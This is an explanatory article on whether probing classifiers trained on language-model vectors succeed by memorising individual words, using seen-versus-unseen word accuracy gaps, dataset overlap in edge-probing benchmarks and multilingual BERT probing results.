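# Probe accuracy on seen and unseen words as a test of lexical memorisation in contextual embeddings

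## What is a probe, and how can it succeed by remembering words?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of language, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal vectors of a language model. The language model's own weights do not change during this training. If the probe predicts the property well on new text, researchers usually conclude that the vectors encode it. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to two studies from 2015, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Probing is now a standard way to examine what a language model has learned from raw text.

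A probe can predict parts of speech accurately even if the vectors only identify the word and hold no information about nouns or verbs. Most words keep the same part of speech most of the time, so the probe can learn each word's label in training and repeat it. For example, if "river" was labelled a noun in training, the probe can label it a noun again. Researchers can check for this by scoring the probe separately on words that occurred in its training data and on words that did not.

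### From a sentence to a score

A type is a distinct word form, and a token is one occurrence of it in text. The sentence "They walk home after a long walk" contains seven word tokens but only six word types, because "walk" occurs twice.

Annotators have given each token a part of speech. "They" is a pronoun, "long" is an adjective, the first "walk" is a verb and the last one is a noun. A Greek grammar of about 100 BC already described eight parts of speech (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Assigning parts of speech to tokens is called part-of-speech tagging, and a tagger's accuracy is the number of correct tags divided by the number of tokens.

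The researcher feeds the whole sentence to the language model. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer takes in one vector per position and outputs a new one for each. The smaller version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 12 layers above its input layer, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. The researcher picks a layer and copies out seven vectors, one for each word. If the model has split a word into pieces, the researcher needs a rule for choosing among the pieces' vectors. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 models this way, used the vector of the last piece.

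Seven vectors, each paired with its tag, make seven training examples. After collecting examples from thousands of sentences, the researcher trains a classifier to predict tags from vectors. The researcher then runs the frozen model on sentences held back from the classifier's training and counts how many tokens the classifier tags correctly.

The classifier is usually a linear probe or a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) defines a linear probe as softmax(Ah + b), where h is the vector. The probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each tag and predicts the tag with the highest sum. An MLP probe computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g sets negative numbers to zero. This hidden step lets it draw curved or broken boundaries between the tags. For vectors of 768 numbers and the 45 tags of the paper's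 English task, a linear probe has 34,560 weights and an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has 813,000, so either can memorise many words.

### Two routes to the right tag

In *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020) name the two ways a probe can succeed. In generalisation, the probe predicts a label from a feature shared by the vectors of different words with that label. If the model's vectors for verbs share such a feature, the probe can learn it from "walk", "eat" and "argue" and then correctly tag "saunter", a word it never saw labelled. In lexical memorisation, the probe identifies the word from its vector and recalls the label that word had in training. This works for "walk", at least when it is a verb, but not for "saunter", because the probe has no label to recall.

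Memorising is easiest from static embeddings, which give each word type the same vector in every sentence. All tokens of "river" share one vector, so the probe only has to map that vector to a label. Even a linear probe can memorise many words this way. If the words' vectors are linearly independent, there are weights that reproduce any labels for them, even random ones, and 768-dimensional vectors allow up to 768 such words.

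Classifiers over word vectors were known to have this problem before probing of large language models took off. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, studied classifiers that took a pair of words, such as "cat" and "animal", and judged whether the first implied the second. A classifier trained on many positive pairs ending in "animal" could learn to accept any pair ending in "animal", which they called lexical memorization. To measure it, they trained classifiers on the identity of the second word alone. On the largest of their five datasets, these reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.960, and adding information about the contexts in which the words occur did not change the score. When they split the data so that training and test pairs shared no words, the best method scored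 0.665. Some of that drop may come from the split itself, which discarded about half the pairs and so changed the test, but a drop of that size is hard to attribute to the split alone.

On a word from the training data, both routes produce the same correct tag, so we cannot tell from accuracy which one the probe used. This would matter less if test sentences contained many new words, but in any two large samples of ordinary sentences, most word occurrences are of words found in both. With static embeddings, the researcher can divide the vocabulary in advance, train on one half and test on the other. Rosa, Musil and Mareček point out that the data cannot be split as cleanly for language models that compute a vector from the whole sentence, because the sentences on both sides will contain "the", "of" and hundreds of other common words.

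### Memorising from vectors that change with the sentence

A contextual embedding is a vector that a model computes for a token in a particular sentence. The two occurrences of "walk" in the example get different vectors, and a tagger needs that difference. In their survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) found that contextual vectors from recurrent networks beat static ones at tagging, and stressed the benefit for words that can be more than one part of speech.

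*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared vectors of the same word across sentences in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, such as the vectors for "dog" in a sentence about running on a road and in another about bacon. The vectors grew less alike from the lower layers to the upper ones. On average, a single fixed vector per word explained less than 5% of the variance in that word's contextual vectors, after correcting for the tendency of all vectors in these models to point in similar directions.

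Contextual embeddings make memorising harder because the probe can no longer attach a word's label to a single point. It has to find a region that contains the word's vectors from sentences unseen in training and excludes words with other labels. For a rare word, it may have only one or two examples from which to estimate that region.

Ethayarajh's 5% figure describes the spread among one word's own vectors, not how much of the word's identity survives. A probe can tell "river" from "argue" as long as their vectors stay apart in some direction, however much they vary in others. Ethayarajh also found that vectors of the same word remain more alike than vectors of different words. Identity accounts for a larger share of the variation when different words are compared. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes 19–38% of the variation in a token's vector to the word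 itself and 56–72% to its particular context.

Li and Subramani provide more direct evidence. They trained linear probes to name a token's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), a task with far more possible answers than part-of-speech tagging. At the input layer, the probe was right for 86% of tokens in both BERT and Llama 3 8B. At the last layer, it was still right for 51% in BERT and 75% in Llama. Rare lexemes accounted for most of the errors, so a probe that relies on memory should do best on frequent words, which also make up most of any text.

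Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in decoder-only transformers, different inputs almost surely lead to different final vectors, and that ordinary training does not undo this. In these models, which include GPT and Llama, each vector depends only on the text up to that point. The researchers also made billions of comparisons across six models and found no two inputs with the same vector. Word identity is therefore always present in principle, but a small classifier may not be able to extract it. Their own method for recovering the text reruns the model on candidate words, position by position, until one matches, which a linear probe cannot do. Still, the theorem strengthens Hewitt and Liang's warning that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding.

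Context seems to reduce memorising a good deal but not eliminate it. Rosa, Musil and Mareček probed a Czech–English translation system for part of speech and measured the seen-unseen gap, the probe's accuracy on seen words minus its accuracy on unseen words. The gap ranged from 4 to 24 points with static embeddings, depending on the probe and the amount of training data, and stayed below 5 points with contextual ones.

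### Unseen by what?

"Unseen" is ambiguous because a probing experiment involves three vocabularies, and a word can be missing from one but common in another.

In tests for lexical memorisation, a seen word is a word type that occurred in the probe's labelled training data, and an unseen word is one that did not. Labelled data is scarce because people have to annotate it. For example, Houghton and colleagues pooled six English treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated sentences, and had 41,095 sentences and 706,323 word tokens.

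The language model was trained on vastly more text than the six treebanks contain. Li and Subramani list about 12.6 billion tokens of pretraining data for BERT and 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 8B, which is roughly twenty million times the size of the treebanks. (The comparison is loose, since pretraining counts usually refer to pieces of words.) A word that is unseen for the probe therefore nearly always appears in the model's pretraining data. The model may have been trained on "saunter" thousands of times, even though the probe has no label for it. Good accuracy on unseen words can show that the probe extends a distinction to words it has no labels for, but it does not test how the model handles a word that is also new to the model.

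Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into subwords, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list that the model treats as single units. The list tends to include common words whole. The Pythia models' tokenizer split none of the words that Houghton and colleagues selected, and the tokenizer of their other model family split only eight. Rarer words are often split, so an unseen word can consist of pieces that appeared many times in other words in the probe's training data.

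### How a high score can hide a gap

Coverage is the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in the probe's training data. Every test token is either seen or unseen, so overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = coverage × seen accuracy + (1 − coverage) × unseen accuracy

As an invented example, suppose coverage is 92%, and the probe correctly tags 98% of seen tokens and 80% of unseen tokens. Its overall accuracy is 0.92 × 98 + 0.08 × 80 ≈ 96.6%. A reader who sees only this figure could conclude that the probe has nearly mastered the task and miss the 18-point gap between seen and unseen tokens.

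Rearranging the formula shows where the gap went:

overall accuracy = seen accuracy − (1 − coverage) × gap

With 92% coverage, only 8% of test words are unseen, so an 18-point gap between accuracy on seen and unseen words lowers the overall score by just 1.4 points. A probe with the same accuracy on seen words that failed on every unseen word would still score 90.2%. A probe that scored 96.6% on both seen and unseen words, which is what pure generalisation might look like, would have the same overall accuracy as the probe with the 18-point gap.

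A lookup table, by comparison, uses no vectors. It stores each word's most common tag in the training data and guesses when a word is missing. Suppose it is right for 92% of seen tokens and 15% of unseen ones. It gets some seen tokens wrong because a word like "walk" sometimes appears in its less common role.

| Invented case, 92% coverage | Seen words | Unseen words | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
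| Probe with no gap | 96.6% | 96.6% | 0 points | 96.6% |
| Probe with a gap | 98% | 80% | 18 points | 96.6% |
| Lookup table | 92% | 15% | 77 points | 85.8% |

An accuracy of 85.8% is respectable for a word list, though real lists do better. Manning and Schütze's textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging* credits Charniak and colleagues with showing in 1993 that a tagger gets about 90% right by always picking each word's most common tag. Hewitt and Liang use a control task that gives each word type one random label. They calculate that perfect memorisation can score at most the coverage plus chance accuracy on the remaining tokens. With the table's numbers and a chance rate of 15%, that limit is 93.2%. The lookup table scores lower only because real words can have more than one tag.

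Ordinary taggers, which learn the task without a probe, show the same effect. *POS Tagging*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives about 95% overall accuracy for a basic statistical tagger that uses short sequences of tags, and 96.2% for TnT, a carefully tuned tagger of the same family. On words absent from their training data, accuracy falls to 55% for the basic tagger and 86% for TnT.

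## How much of a standard test set could be answered from memory?

The 92% coverage in the invented example is close to what researchers find in practice. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, searched 17 common probing datasets, covering 10 tasks, for test items that also occur in the training data. They found that the share of repeated items was 90% to 98% for part-of-speech tagging and much lower, down to 3%, for tasks about pairs of phrases. They then removed the repeated items and compared trained models with untrained encoders of the same design, which have random weights.

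Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes on an untrained encoder's vectors often score nearly as well as probes on trained vectors, even though the untrained encoder has learned nothing about language. Some researchers responded by changing the probe, for example by using description-length probes, which also measure how hard the labels are to learn. Ray Choudhury and Kalra instead suspected the test data. If most test items repeat words from the probe's training data, the probe can score well as long as the encoder keeps words distinguishable.

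### Looking up the answer

The 17 datasets belong to edge probing, a family of tests in which the probe labels a stretch of text or a pair of stretches. In part-of-speech tagging, the item is one word. In named-entity recognition, it can be a whole name, such as "Barack Obama", labelled "person". In semantic role labelling, the item is a verb and a phrase, such as "spilled" and "the waiter", and the label marks the waiter as the one who did the spilling. For a phrase of several words, Ray Choudhury and Kalra gave the probe the average of the words' top-layer vectors. For a pair, they also averaged the vectors of the two phrases.

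They defined three ways of answering that use no vectors at all:

- Mem-Exact applies to a test item that occurs in the training data with only one label. If "Google" is always an organisation there, the classifier can copy that label.
- Mem-Freq also handles items with several labels. If "Google" is sometimes the company and sometimes the search engine, the classifier goes by how often each label occurred.
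- Mem-Uniform is a baseline that picks among the labels with equal probability.

Mem-Exact covered 98% of the part-of-speech test items in OntoNotes (a large corpus of mixed genres), 97% in the Penn Treebank and 90% in the English Web Treebank. It covered 71% of the names in OntoNotes, 45% of the phrases in a phrase-type task, and 32% of the items in semantic role labelling. Coverage was lowest, at about 3%, on a SemEval dataset on the relation between two nouns.

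The amount of training data explains part of this range. The English Web Treebank has about 205,000 training tokens, the Penn Treebank 950,000 and OntoNotes 2.1 million, and the shares rise in the same order. The size of the item matters more, because a pair repeats only if both of its members occur together again, and the SemEval dataset has just 8,000 training pairs.

Researchers had already measured this overlap for named entities. Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, counted seen and unseen names in a range of test sets, and in one news test set 72% were unseen. Overlap is much higher in the two main English benchmarks. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, found that 52% of the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set and 67% of those in OntoNotes occur in the training data with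 the same type. In CoNLL-2003 the figure was 82% for places and 14% for people. They call this much overlap unrealistic because a system in use has to process far more text than anyone annotated for it.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra's share for CoNLL-2003 is higher, at 87%. Their version of the dataset seems to have an item for every token, including the many that are not names, and words like "the" repeat often.

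### Seen words, or words with one label?

The part-of-speech shares are too high for the definition of Mem-Exact. Many of the most common English words, such as "that", "back" and "put", can take several tags. In Jurafsky and Martin's counts for the Wall Street Journal text of the Penn Treebank, words with a single tag make up only 45% of tokens. A training set is smaller than the whole corpus and will miss some rare second tags, so the share for a real test set would be a little higher than 45%, but not 97%.

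The plain share of seen words fits much better. *TnT*, the paper that introduced the TnT tagger, reports that 2.9% of Penn Treebank test tokens were unknown, so 97.1% were seen. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's figure is 97.11%. *A Robust Transformation-Based Learning Approach Using Ripple Down Rules for Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2014) reports 2.8% unknown on a different split of the same treebank. In *Modeling Composite Labels for Neural Morphological Tagging*, Tkachenko and Sirts (2018) used an English treebank with exactly as many training and test tokens as the English Web Treebank dataset. In that treebank, 9.1% of test tokens were unseen, so 90.9% were seen, compared with 89.7% for Mem-Exact. Mem-Exact may be 1.2 points lower because it counted only words that had occurred in training with the same tag as in the test, but this is a guess.

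The published shares also contradict each other under the printed definitions. For the English Web Treebank, Mem-Exact covers 90% and Mem-Freq covers 43%. If Mem-Freq includes words with one label, which it would always label correctly, its share must be at least 90%. If it excludes them, the two shares cover different words and cannot total more than 100%, yet they add up to 133%.

The share of OntoNotes items that could be labelled correctly from memory is lower than 98%, and an earlier paper gives a better estimate. In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) built a classifier that returned the training label for any item it had stored and guessed a label for the rest. It scored 88.7% on OntoNotes parts of speech, while a probe on BERT scored 96.1%. For the Wall Street Journal, Jurafsky and Martin report that always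 choosing a word's most common tag is about 92% accurate. Roughly nine in ten items in these English tagging tests can therefore be labelled correctly from memory alone, even though more than 97% of the words are familiar.

The discrepancy also changes what the filtered test sets contain. By the printed definition, removing the Mem-Exact items would leave every ambiguous word, and the filtered test would mostly measure whether a probe can choose between the known tags of words like "back". If Mem-Exact instead counts seen words, the filtered test consists almost entirely of unseen words, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra's experiment is effectively a seen-unseen comparison, at least for part-of-speech tagging.

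If the guess about matching tags is right, some seen words also remain after the filter. The filter leaves about 2,580 of the 25,097 test tokens in the English Web Treebank, and about 2,280 of those are unseen words by Tkachenko and Sirts's count. The other 290 or so would be words that had a different tag in training, such as "walk" as a noun when the training data only had it as a verb. Answering from memory would give the wrong tag for these. *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models* (2020) found a similar effect in CoNLL names, where entities that had a different label in training were harder than new entities.

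### Accuracy on what remains

On the filtered English Web Treebank, a linear probe was right for 79.7% of tokens with trained BERT and 25.9% with untrained BERT. The results were similar for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, at 83.7% trained and 24.6% untrained.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra do not give accuracy on the items they removed, but it follows from their other figures. They report that filtering lowered accuracy by 15.5% for BERT and 59.2% for the untrained encoder, as a percentage of the accuracy on the full test set. Full accuracy was therefore 79.7 / (1 − 0.155) ≈ 94.4% for BERT and 25.9 / (1 − 0.592) ≈ 63.5% for the untrained encoder. Since full accuracy is a weighted average of the two parts, accuracy on the removed items was:

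BERT: (94.4 − 0.103 × 79.7) / 0.897 ≈ 96%

untrained encoder: (63.5 − 0.103 × 25.9) / 0.897 ≈ 68%

The same calculation works for the other datasets. In this table, the columns for removed items are calculated, and the columns for remaining items are published figures, rounded. All figures are for linear probes.

| Dataset | Share removed | BERT, removed items | BERT, remaining items | Untrained, removed items | Untrained, remaining items |
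|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Web Treebank, part of speech | 90% | 96% | 80% | 68% | 26% |
| Penn Treebank, part of speech | 97% | 97% | 83% | 67% | 25% |
| OntoNotes, part of speech | 98% | 97% | 82% | 63% | 17% |
| CoNLL-2003, named entities | 87% | 98% | 88% | 87% | 54% |
| OntoNotes, semantic roles | 32% | 85% | 68% | 65% | 44% |
| Penn Treebank, dependency arcs | 68% | 71% | 64% | 68% | 63% |
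| SemEval, noun relations | 3% | 87% | 55% | 27% | 22% |

The untrained encoder's part-of-speech results are what we would expect if its probe relies on memory. Random weights do not group nouns with nouns or verbs with verbs, so the probe can do little more than guess a common tag for words it did not see in training. It does far better on seen words because the vectors still contain some information about which word was the input.

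However, the untrained encoder's 63.5% on the full English Web Treebank is far below the roughly 90% that a word list achieves on other English text, so random layers must make a word's identity hard for a linear probe to recover. An MLP probe recovered more of it. By the same calculation, its accuracy was 79% on the removed items, while its accuracy on the remaining items rose only to 31%. An untrained encoder's score therefore cannot be used as an upper limit on what memory could contribute to BERT's score.

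BERT's 80% on the remaining words is hard to explain by recall, since the probe has no stored label for most of them. The 16-point gap between 96% and 80% is less certain. If the remaining items include 290 familiar words in new roles, and the probe got every one wrong, its accuracy on truly unseen words would be 90%, only about 5 points below its accuracy on all seen words. For the untrained encoder, the same assumption still leaves a gap of 38 points. The contrast between the two encoders remains either way, but the size of BERT's gap depends on an undocumented detail of the filter.

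The percentages can also mislead because they measure loss relative to starting accuracy, so an encoder that starts lower shows a larger percentage for the same loss in points. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report that the untrained encoder lost a larger percentage than the trained one in 11 of the 17 datasets, and more than twice as much in 8 of those. In part-of-speech tagging, the untrained encoder lost far more by either measure. In the phrase-type task, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 13.3% on BERT and 17.4% on the untrained encoder, but BERT lost more points (9.6 against 8.0). With the MLP probe, the untrained encoder lost more by both measures.

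Taillé and colleagues found a similar masking effect without using untrained encoders. In one set-up, a linear map scored entity labels from each word's vector, and a further layer chose the best sequence of labels. On CoNLL names that repeated from training, BERT's vectors gave an F1 of 93.2 and static embeddings gave 92.2. On names that shared no significant word with any training name of the same type, the scores were 73.7 and 61.7. The two kinds of vector would have looked nearly equal on a test set made up only of repeats.

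Repeats between the training and test sets can also hide damage to a model. Ray Choudhury and colleagues trained BERT further on question answering and then probed it again for named entities. The worst of the resulting encoders lost 4.8 points on items that could be answered from memory and 12.5 points on the rest.

### Where the untrained encoder loses no more than BERT

The pattern fails in six datasets. Four of them are small: the SemEval noun relations, two sets on semantic proto-roles (properties of a participant, such as whether it is aware of the event or changes state), and a set of difficult pronouns called DPR. Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute this to the filter removing too little to matter. The arithmetic supports their explanation for three of the four. The drop in score equals the share of items removed times the difference in accuracy between removed and remaining items.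 The filter removes 3.35% of SemEval, so even a 50-point difference would lower the score by only 1.7 points.

In the SemEval row of the table, BERT's probe did 32 points better on the repeated pairs than on the others, while the untrained encoder's probe did only 5 points better. This may be because 8,000 training examples are too few for a probe to memorise anything from random vectors, but the figures are rough because they are based on about 91 test items.

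DPR needs a different explanation, because the filter removed 29% of it. The linear probes on BERT and on the untrained encoder were right for 48% and 50% of the remaining items. The task is a yes-or-no question about whether a pronoun refers to a given phrase, so both probes were at about chance, and the untrained encoder had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

Coreference in OntoNotes, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, also looked like an exception at first, because the accuracy of linear probes went up after filtering. The answer is "no" for 78% of the test pairs, so a probe can score well by nearly always answering "no", and removing items can change the score it gets that way. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra resampled the data to balance the two answers, they found that filtering lowered accuracy more for the untrained encoders than for the trained ones, and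 they count the dataset among their 11.

The two remaining exceptions, both in dependency arc prediction, are large datasets with much repetition. In this task, the probe judges whether two words in a sentence have a direct grammatical link, as "red" and "car" do in "a red car". Mem-Exact covers 42% of the test pairs in the English Web Treebank and 68% in the Penn Treebank. Yet the untrained encoder's losses were about the same as BERT's in the first and smaller in the second. Ray Choudhury and Kalra call the dependence on the task surprising and rule out dataset size and the number of labels as causes. Their argument about labels is weak, because the closely related task of naming the type of link shows the usual pattern and has about 40 labels, whereas arc prediction has two.

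The way they combined the two words offers a likelier explanation for the linear probe. It receives the average of two vectors, and a linear function of an average splits into separate parts:

A(h₁ + h₂)/2 + b = ½Ah₁ + ½Ah₂ + b

Each word contributes to the score independently of the other. The probe can learn that some words tend to occur in linked pairs, but it cannot store that "red" goes with "car" and not with "quickly", so having seen a pair before helps little. One word is often enough to identify the type of link, however. For example, "the" is nearly always the determiner of another word, and a probe can memorise that from single words.

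An MLP probe, which can combine the two words, still showed no larger loss for the untrained encoder. On the remaining Penn Treebank pairs, that encoder reached 80%, against 87% for BERT. Those pairs had not occurred in training, but the individual words could have. A probe could therefore still have used what it had memorised about each word separately, as the classifiers of Levy and colleagues did when they learned to accept any pair ending in "animal". Ruling this out would require removing every test pair that contains a word from the training data, which would leave very few pairs in ordinary sentences.

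## What does a simple comparison of seen and unseen words show?

A researcher can score test words that also appear in the training data separately instead of discarding them. After training the probe as usual, the researcher lists the word types in its training data and uses the list to mark each test token as seen or unseen. The seen-unseen gap is the difference between the probe's scores on the two groups. This takes no extra training, so anyone who still has a probe's test predictions can do it.

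Developers of part-of-speech taggers reported separate accuracies for known and unknown words long before anyone probed large language models. For German newspaper text, *TnT* gives 97.7% accuracy on known words and 89.0% on unknown ones, a gap of 8.7 points. The tagger was known to memorise because it stores each word's tags by design, whereas researchers use the gap to try to find out whether a probe memorises.

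### One probe per language, or one for six

Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, made this comparison for multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They probed it in Afrikaans, Croatian, Finnish, Hebrew, Korean, Spanish and Turkish. Afrikaans words have few forms, while Finnish and Turkish words can take many endings.

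Shapiro and colleagues trained linear probes that predict many labels at once. For example, a probe should label the Hebrew word for "she" as a pronoun, third person, singular and feminine. Each probe has a separate yes-or-no output for each label, and the number of labels ranges from 35 in Korean to 89 in Finnish. For each language, they used 800 training sentences and trained a separate probe on the input layer and on each even-numbered layer up to the twelfth. Where the model had split a word into subwords, they added the subwords' vectors together.

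They scored the probes by F1, pooled over all labels:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of labels the probe assigned correctly, FP the number it assigned wrongly, and FN the number it missed. Because of the pooling, a verb with six labels affects the score more than a preposition with one.

They then trained multilingual probes on combined sentences from six languages, with a shared set of 72 labels. They left out Korean because its dataset was poorly documented. The table gives F1 at layer 6, where the single-language probes did best, and compares the gaps of the single-language and multilingual probes across layers.

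| Language | Training tokens | F1, single-language probe | F1, multilingual probe | Multilingual probe's gap, next to the single-language probe's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 24,345 | 0.97 | 0.93 | Generally larger, less so in later layers |
| Afrikaans | 21,160 | 0.95 | 0.91 | Very similar |
| Croatian | 17,811 | 0.92 | 0.87 | Mostly smaller |
| Hebrew | 16,061 | 0.87 | 0.84 | Mostly smaller |
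| Finnish | 10,786 | 0.87 | 0.83 | Mostly smaller |
| Turkish | 8,244 | 0.83 | 0.76 | Mostly smaller |

In the four languages with smaller gaps, the difference was clearest in the later layers. Spanish and Afrikaans had the largest gaps with both kinds of probe. Some Hebrew and Turkish probes did better on unseen words than on seen ones.

Shapiro and colleagues reason that a probe reading grammatical features from the vectors should do about equally well on seen and unseen words. They conclude that the single-language probes, which had the simpler task, memorised more. The multilingual probes were also worse at learning random labels for words, a check that *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) still uses. The multilingual probes tended to do better on labels found in only one language, such as Finnish infinitive forms. But Shapiro and colleagues accept that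 a probe could learn those labels either by memorising words or by reading grammatical features, so this last result is weak evidence.

They suggest that Spanish and Afrikaans break the pattern because their larger training sets gave the multilingual probes more chance to memorise. But Spanish has only 1.4 times as many training tokens as Croatian, and Afrikaans only 1.2 times. Rosa, Musil and Mareček also found the opposite trend in their translation system, where the gap shrank as training data grew.

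The kind of words left unseen may matter more. In Turkish, the 8,244 training tokens will leave out many common nouns in their common forms, so the unseen words are fairly ordinary. Spanish has three times as much training data and fewer forms per word, so its unseen words are probably more unusual and harder for any probe.

### Languages with no training labels

Shapiro and colleagues also ran the probes on Arabic, Chinese, Marathi, Slovenian, Tagalog and Yoruba. Multilingual BERT's pretraining included all six languages, but the probes were trained without labels from any of them. Almost every word was therefore unseen, so a probe that had only memorised words should have scored at about chance.

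Many probes did much better. The Croatian probe reached an F1 of 0.70 on Slovenian, and the Hebrew probe reached 0.56 on Arabic. Across the six languages, the probes transferred fairly well for nouns and verbs, but they did poorly on adjectives in Chinese, Tagalog and Yoruba. The multilingual probe scored 0.90 on Tagalog verbs, and no single-language probe scored above 0.79, but the Tagalog test set has only 292 tokens.

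Some of the Slovenian score could still come from memory. Slovenian and Croatian share several auxiliary verbs, including "bi", which marks the conditional, and the Croatian probe scored 0.95 on that label. The Arabic result is better evidence because Hebrew and Arabic use different scripts, so the probe could not have recognised Arabic words by their spelling.

These results show that the probes generalise to some extent, but not how much they memorise in the languages they were trained on, since a probe can do both. The Hebrew probe's F1 fell from 0.87 on Hebrew to 0.56 on Arabic, but that drop reflects differences between the languages as well as any advantage the probe had from memorising Hebrew words.

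### A smaller gap with a lower score

Comparing two probes on the same language has an advantage over looking at one gap alone: both probes face the same test words, so hard words are equally hard for both. But the multilingual probes also had lower overall scores, and this complicates the claim that they generalise better. The coverage formula can be rearranged to give the score on unseen words:

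unseen score = overall score − coverage × gap

If the overall score falls, the unseen score rises only if the gap shrinks by more than the fall divided by coverage. In Croatian, the overall score at layer 6 fell by 5 points. With an invented coverage of 70%, the gap would have to shrink by more than 7 points before the multilingual probe did any better on unseen words. Even with coverage near 100%, it would have to shrink by more than 5. (F1 follows the formula only roughly, because it is not a plain average over tokens.)

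If the gap shrank by less than that, the multilingual probe was worse on both groups and lost more accuracy on seen words. This may have happened to some extent with Croatian determiners, such as the words for "this" and "my". Their F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.65 at layer 8 and from 0.88 to 0.60 at layer 10, while adjectives lost only 2 or 3 points. Determiners are a small class of common words, so most would have occurred in training, and lower accuracy on them narrows the gap. However, Croatian has no articles, so determiners are too few to explain a large change.

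The Spanish case is clearer. Wherever the gap grew and the overall score fell, the multilingual probe must have done worse on unseen words.

### A gap from the mix of labels

Seen and unseen words also differ in their parts of speech. Prepositions, determiners, pronouns and conjunctions are closed classes, with few members and almost no new ones. Even a small training set contains most of these words, so unseen words are nearly all nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numbers. *A Hybrid Environment for Syntax-Semantic Tagging* describes early taggers that assumed this and allowed an unknown word any tag except those of the closed classes.

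The closed classes were also easier to classify in Afrikaans. At layer 6, the single-language probe's F1 was 0.98 or 0.99 for prepositions, determiners, pronouns and conjunctions, compared with 0.93 for verbs, 0.89 for adjectives and 0.86 for adverbs.

An invented example shows how this alone can produce a gap. Suppose a probe never memorises and is right for 99% of function words (the closed classes), 95% of nouns and 85% of adjectives, whether or not it has seen the word before.

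| | Accuracy | Seen tokens | Correct | Unseen tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 99% | 500 | 495 | 0 | 0 |
| Nouns | 95% | 300 | 285 | 60 | 57 |
| Adjectives | 85% | 200 | 170 | 40 | 34 |
| All | | 1,000 | 950 | 100 | 91 |

The probe scores 95% on seen words and 91% on unseen ones. The gap comes entirely from function words, and it disappears when nouns are compared with nouns and adjectives with adjectives.

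In a real experiment, the high score on function words may reflect memorising. The Afrikaans probe scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the same four classes at the input layer, before the model had used any context, so word identity alone is enough to reach such scores. Because there are hardly any unseen function words to test, the comparison cannot show whether the probe would recognise a new one.

### A gap from rare words

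Seen and unseen words with the same label still differ in frequency. A word that is missing from 800 sentences is usually less common in the model's pretraining data too, and the model may represent it less well. Any probe would then do worse on that word, even if it hadn't memorised any words.

Several studies found that BERT represents rare and frequent words differently. According to *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), the input vectors of frequent words lie close together near the origin, while those of rare words are farther out and sparser. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, found that frequent and rare words also differ in the geometry of their contextual vectors. The resulting distortions in word similarity persisted in multilingual BERT, the model that Shapiro and colleagues probed.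 A probe gets most of its training tokens from frequent words, so the boundaries it learns may fit rare words poorly.

Tokenizers also split some rare words badly. For example, *Rare Words* (2019) notes that BERT's tokenizer splits "unicycle" into "un", "ic", "y" and "cle". Replacing BERT's input vectors for rare words with better ones substantially improved its performance on a test of how words relate to each other, which suggests that the original vectors had hurt its performance.

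However, *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) found that similarity estimates were not always worse for rarer words than for common ones, although splitting made them worse for words with one meaning and for verbs with several. One suggested reason is that the surrounding sentence supplies some of the meaning. All these studies measured meaning or geometry, not how many points of accuracy a part-of-speech probe loses on rare words.

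*XL-WiC* (2020), a benchmark rather than a probing study, shows that the gap between seen and unseen words can depend on the language model. The task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Multilingual models scored 1 to 12 points lower on words that had not been target words in training. The paper attributes this to a vocabulary shared among many languages, which leaves less knowledge stored about each word. Models built for one language had smaller drops, and a French one scored 0.4 points higher on the unseen words.

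### When the gap is zero or negative

A probe that generalises perfectly should have a gap of zero if the seen and unseen words are equally hard. Memorising should normally push the gap above zero. A clearly negative gap, like those of some Hebrew and Turkish probes, therefore suggests that the unseen words were easier. Shapiro and colleagues call the negative gaps impressive in an early version of their paper, but a difference in difficulty large enough to make some gaps negative could also make others positive without any memorisation.

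Unseen words can be easier to classify because they don't include common words with several uses, such as "that", which can be a determiner, a pronoun or a conjunction. Memorising is least reliable for common words with several uses.

This can hide memorising. Suppose the probe tags only 85% of the function words in the invented example correctly, and memorising adds 3 points to its accuracy on seen nouns and adjectives. It now tags 425 function words, 294 nouns and 176 adjectives correctly, or 89.5% of the seen tokens. It still tags 91% of the unseen tokens correctly, so the gap is −1.5 points, even though memorising helped with every kind of word that occurs in both groups.

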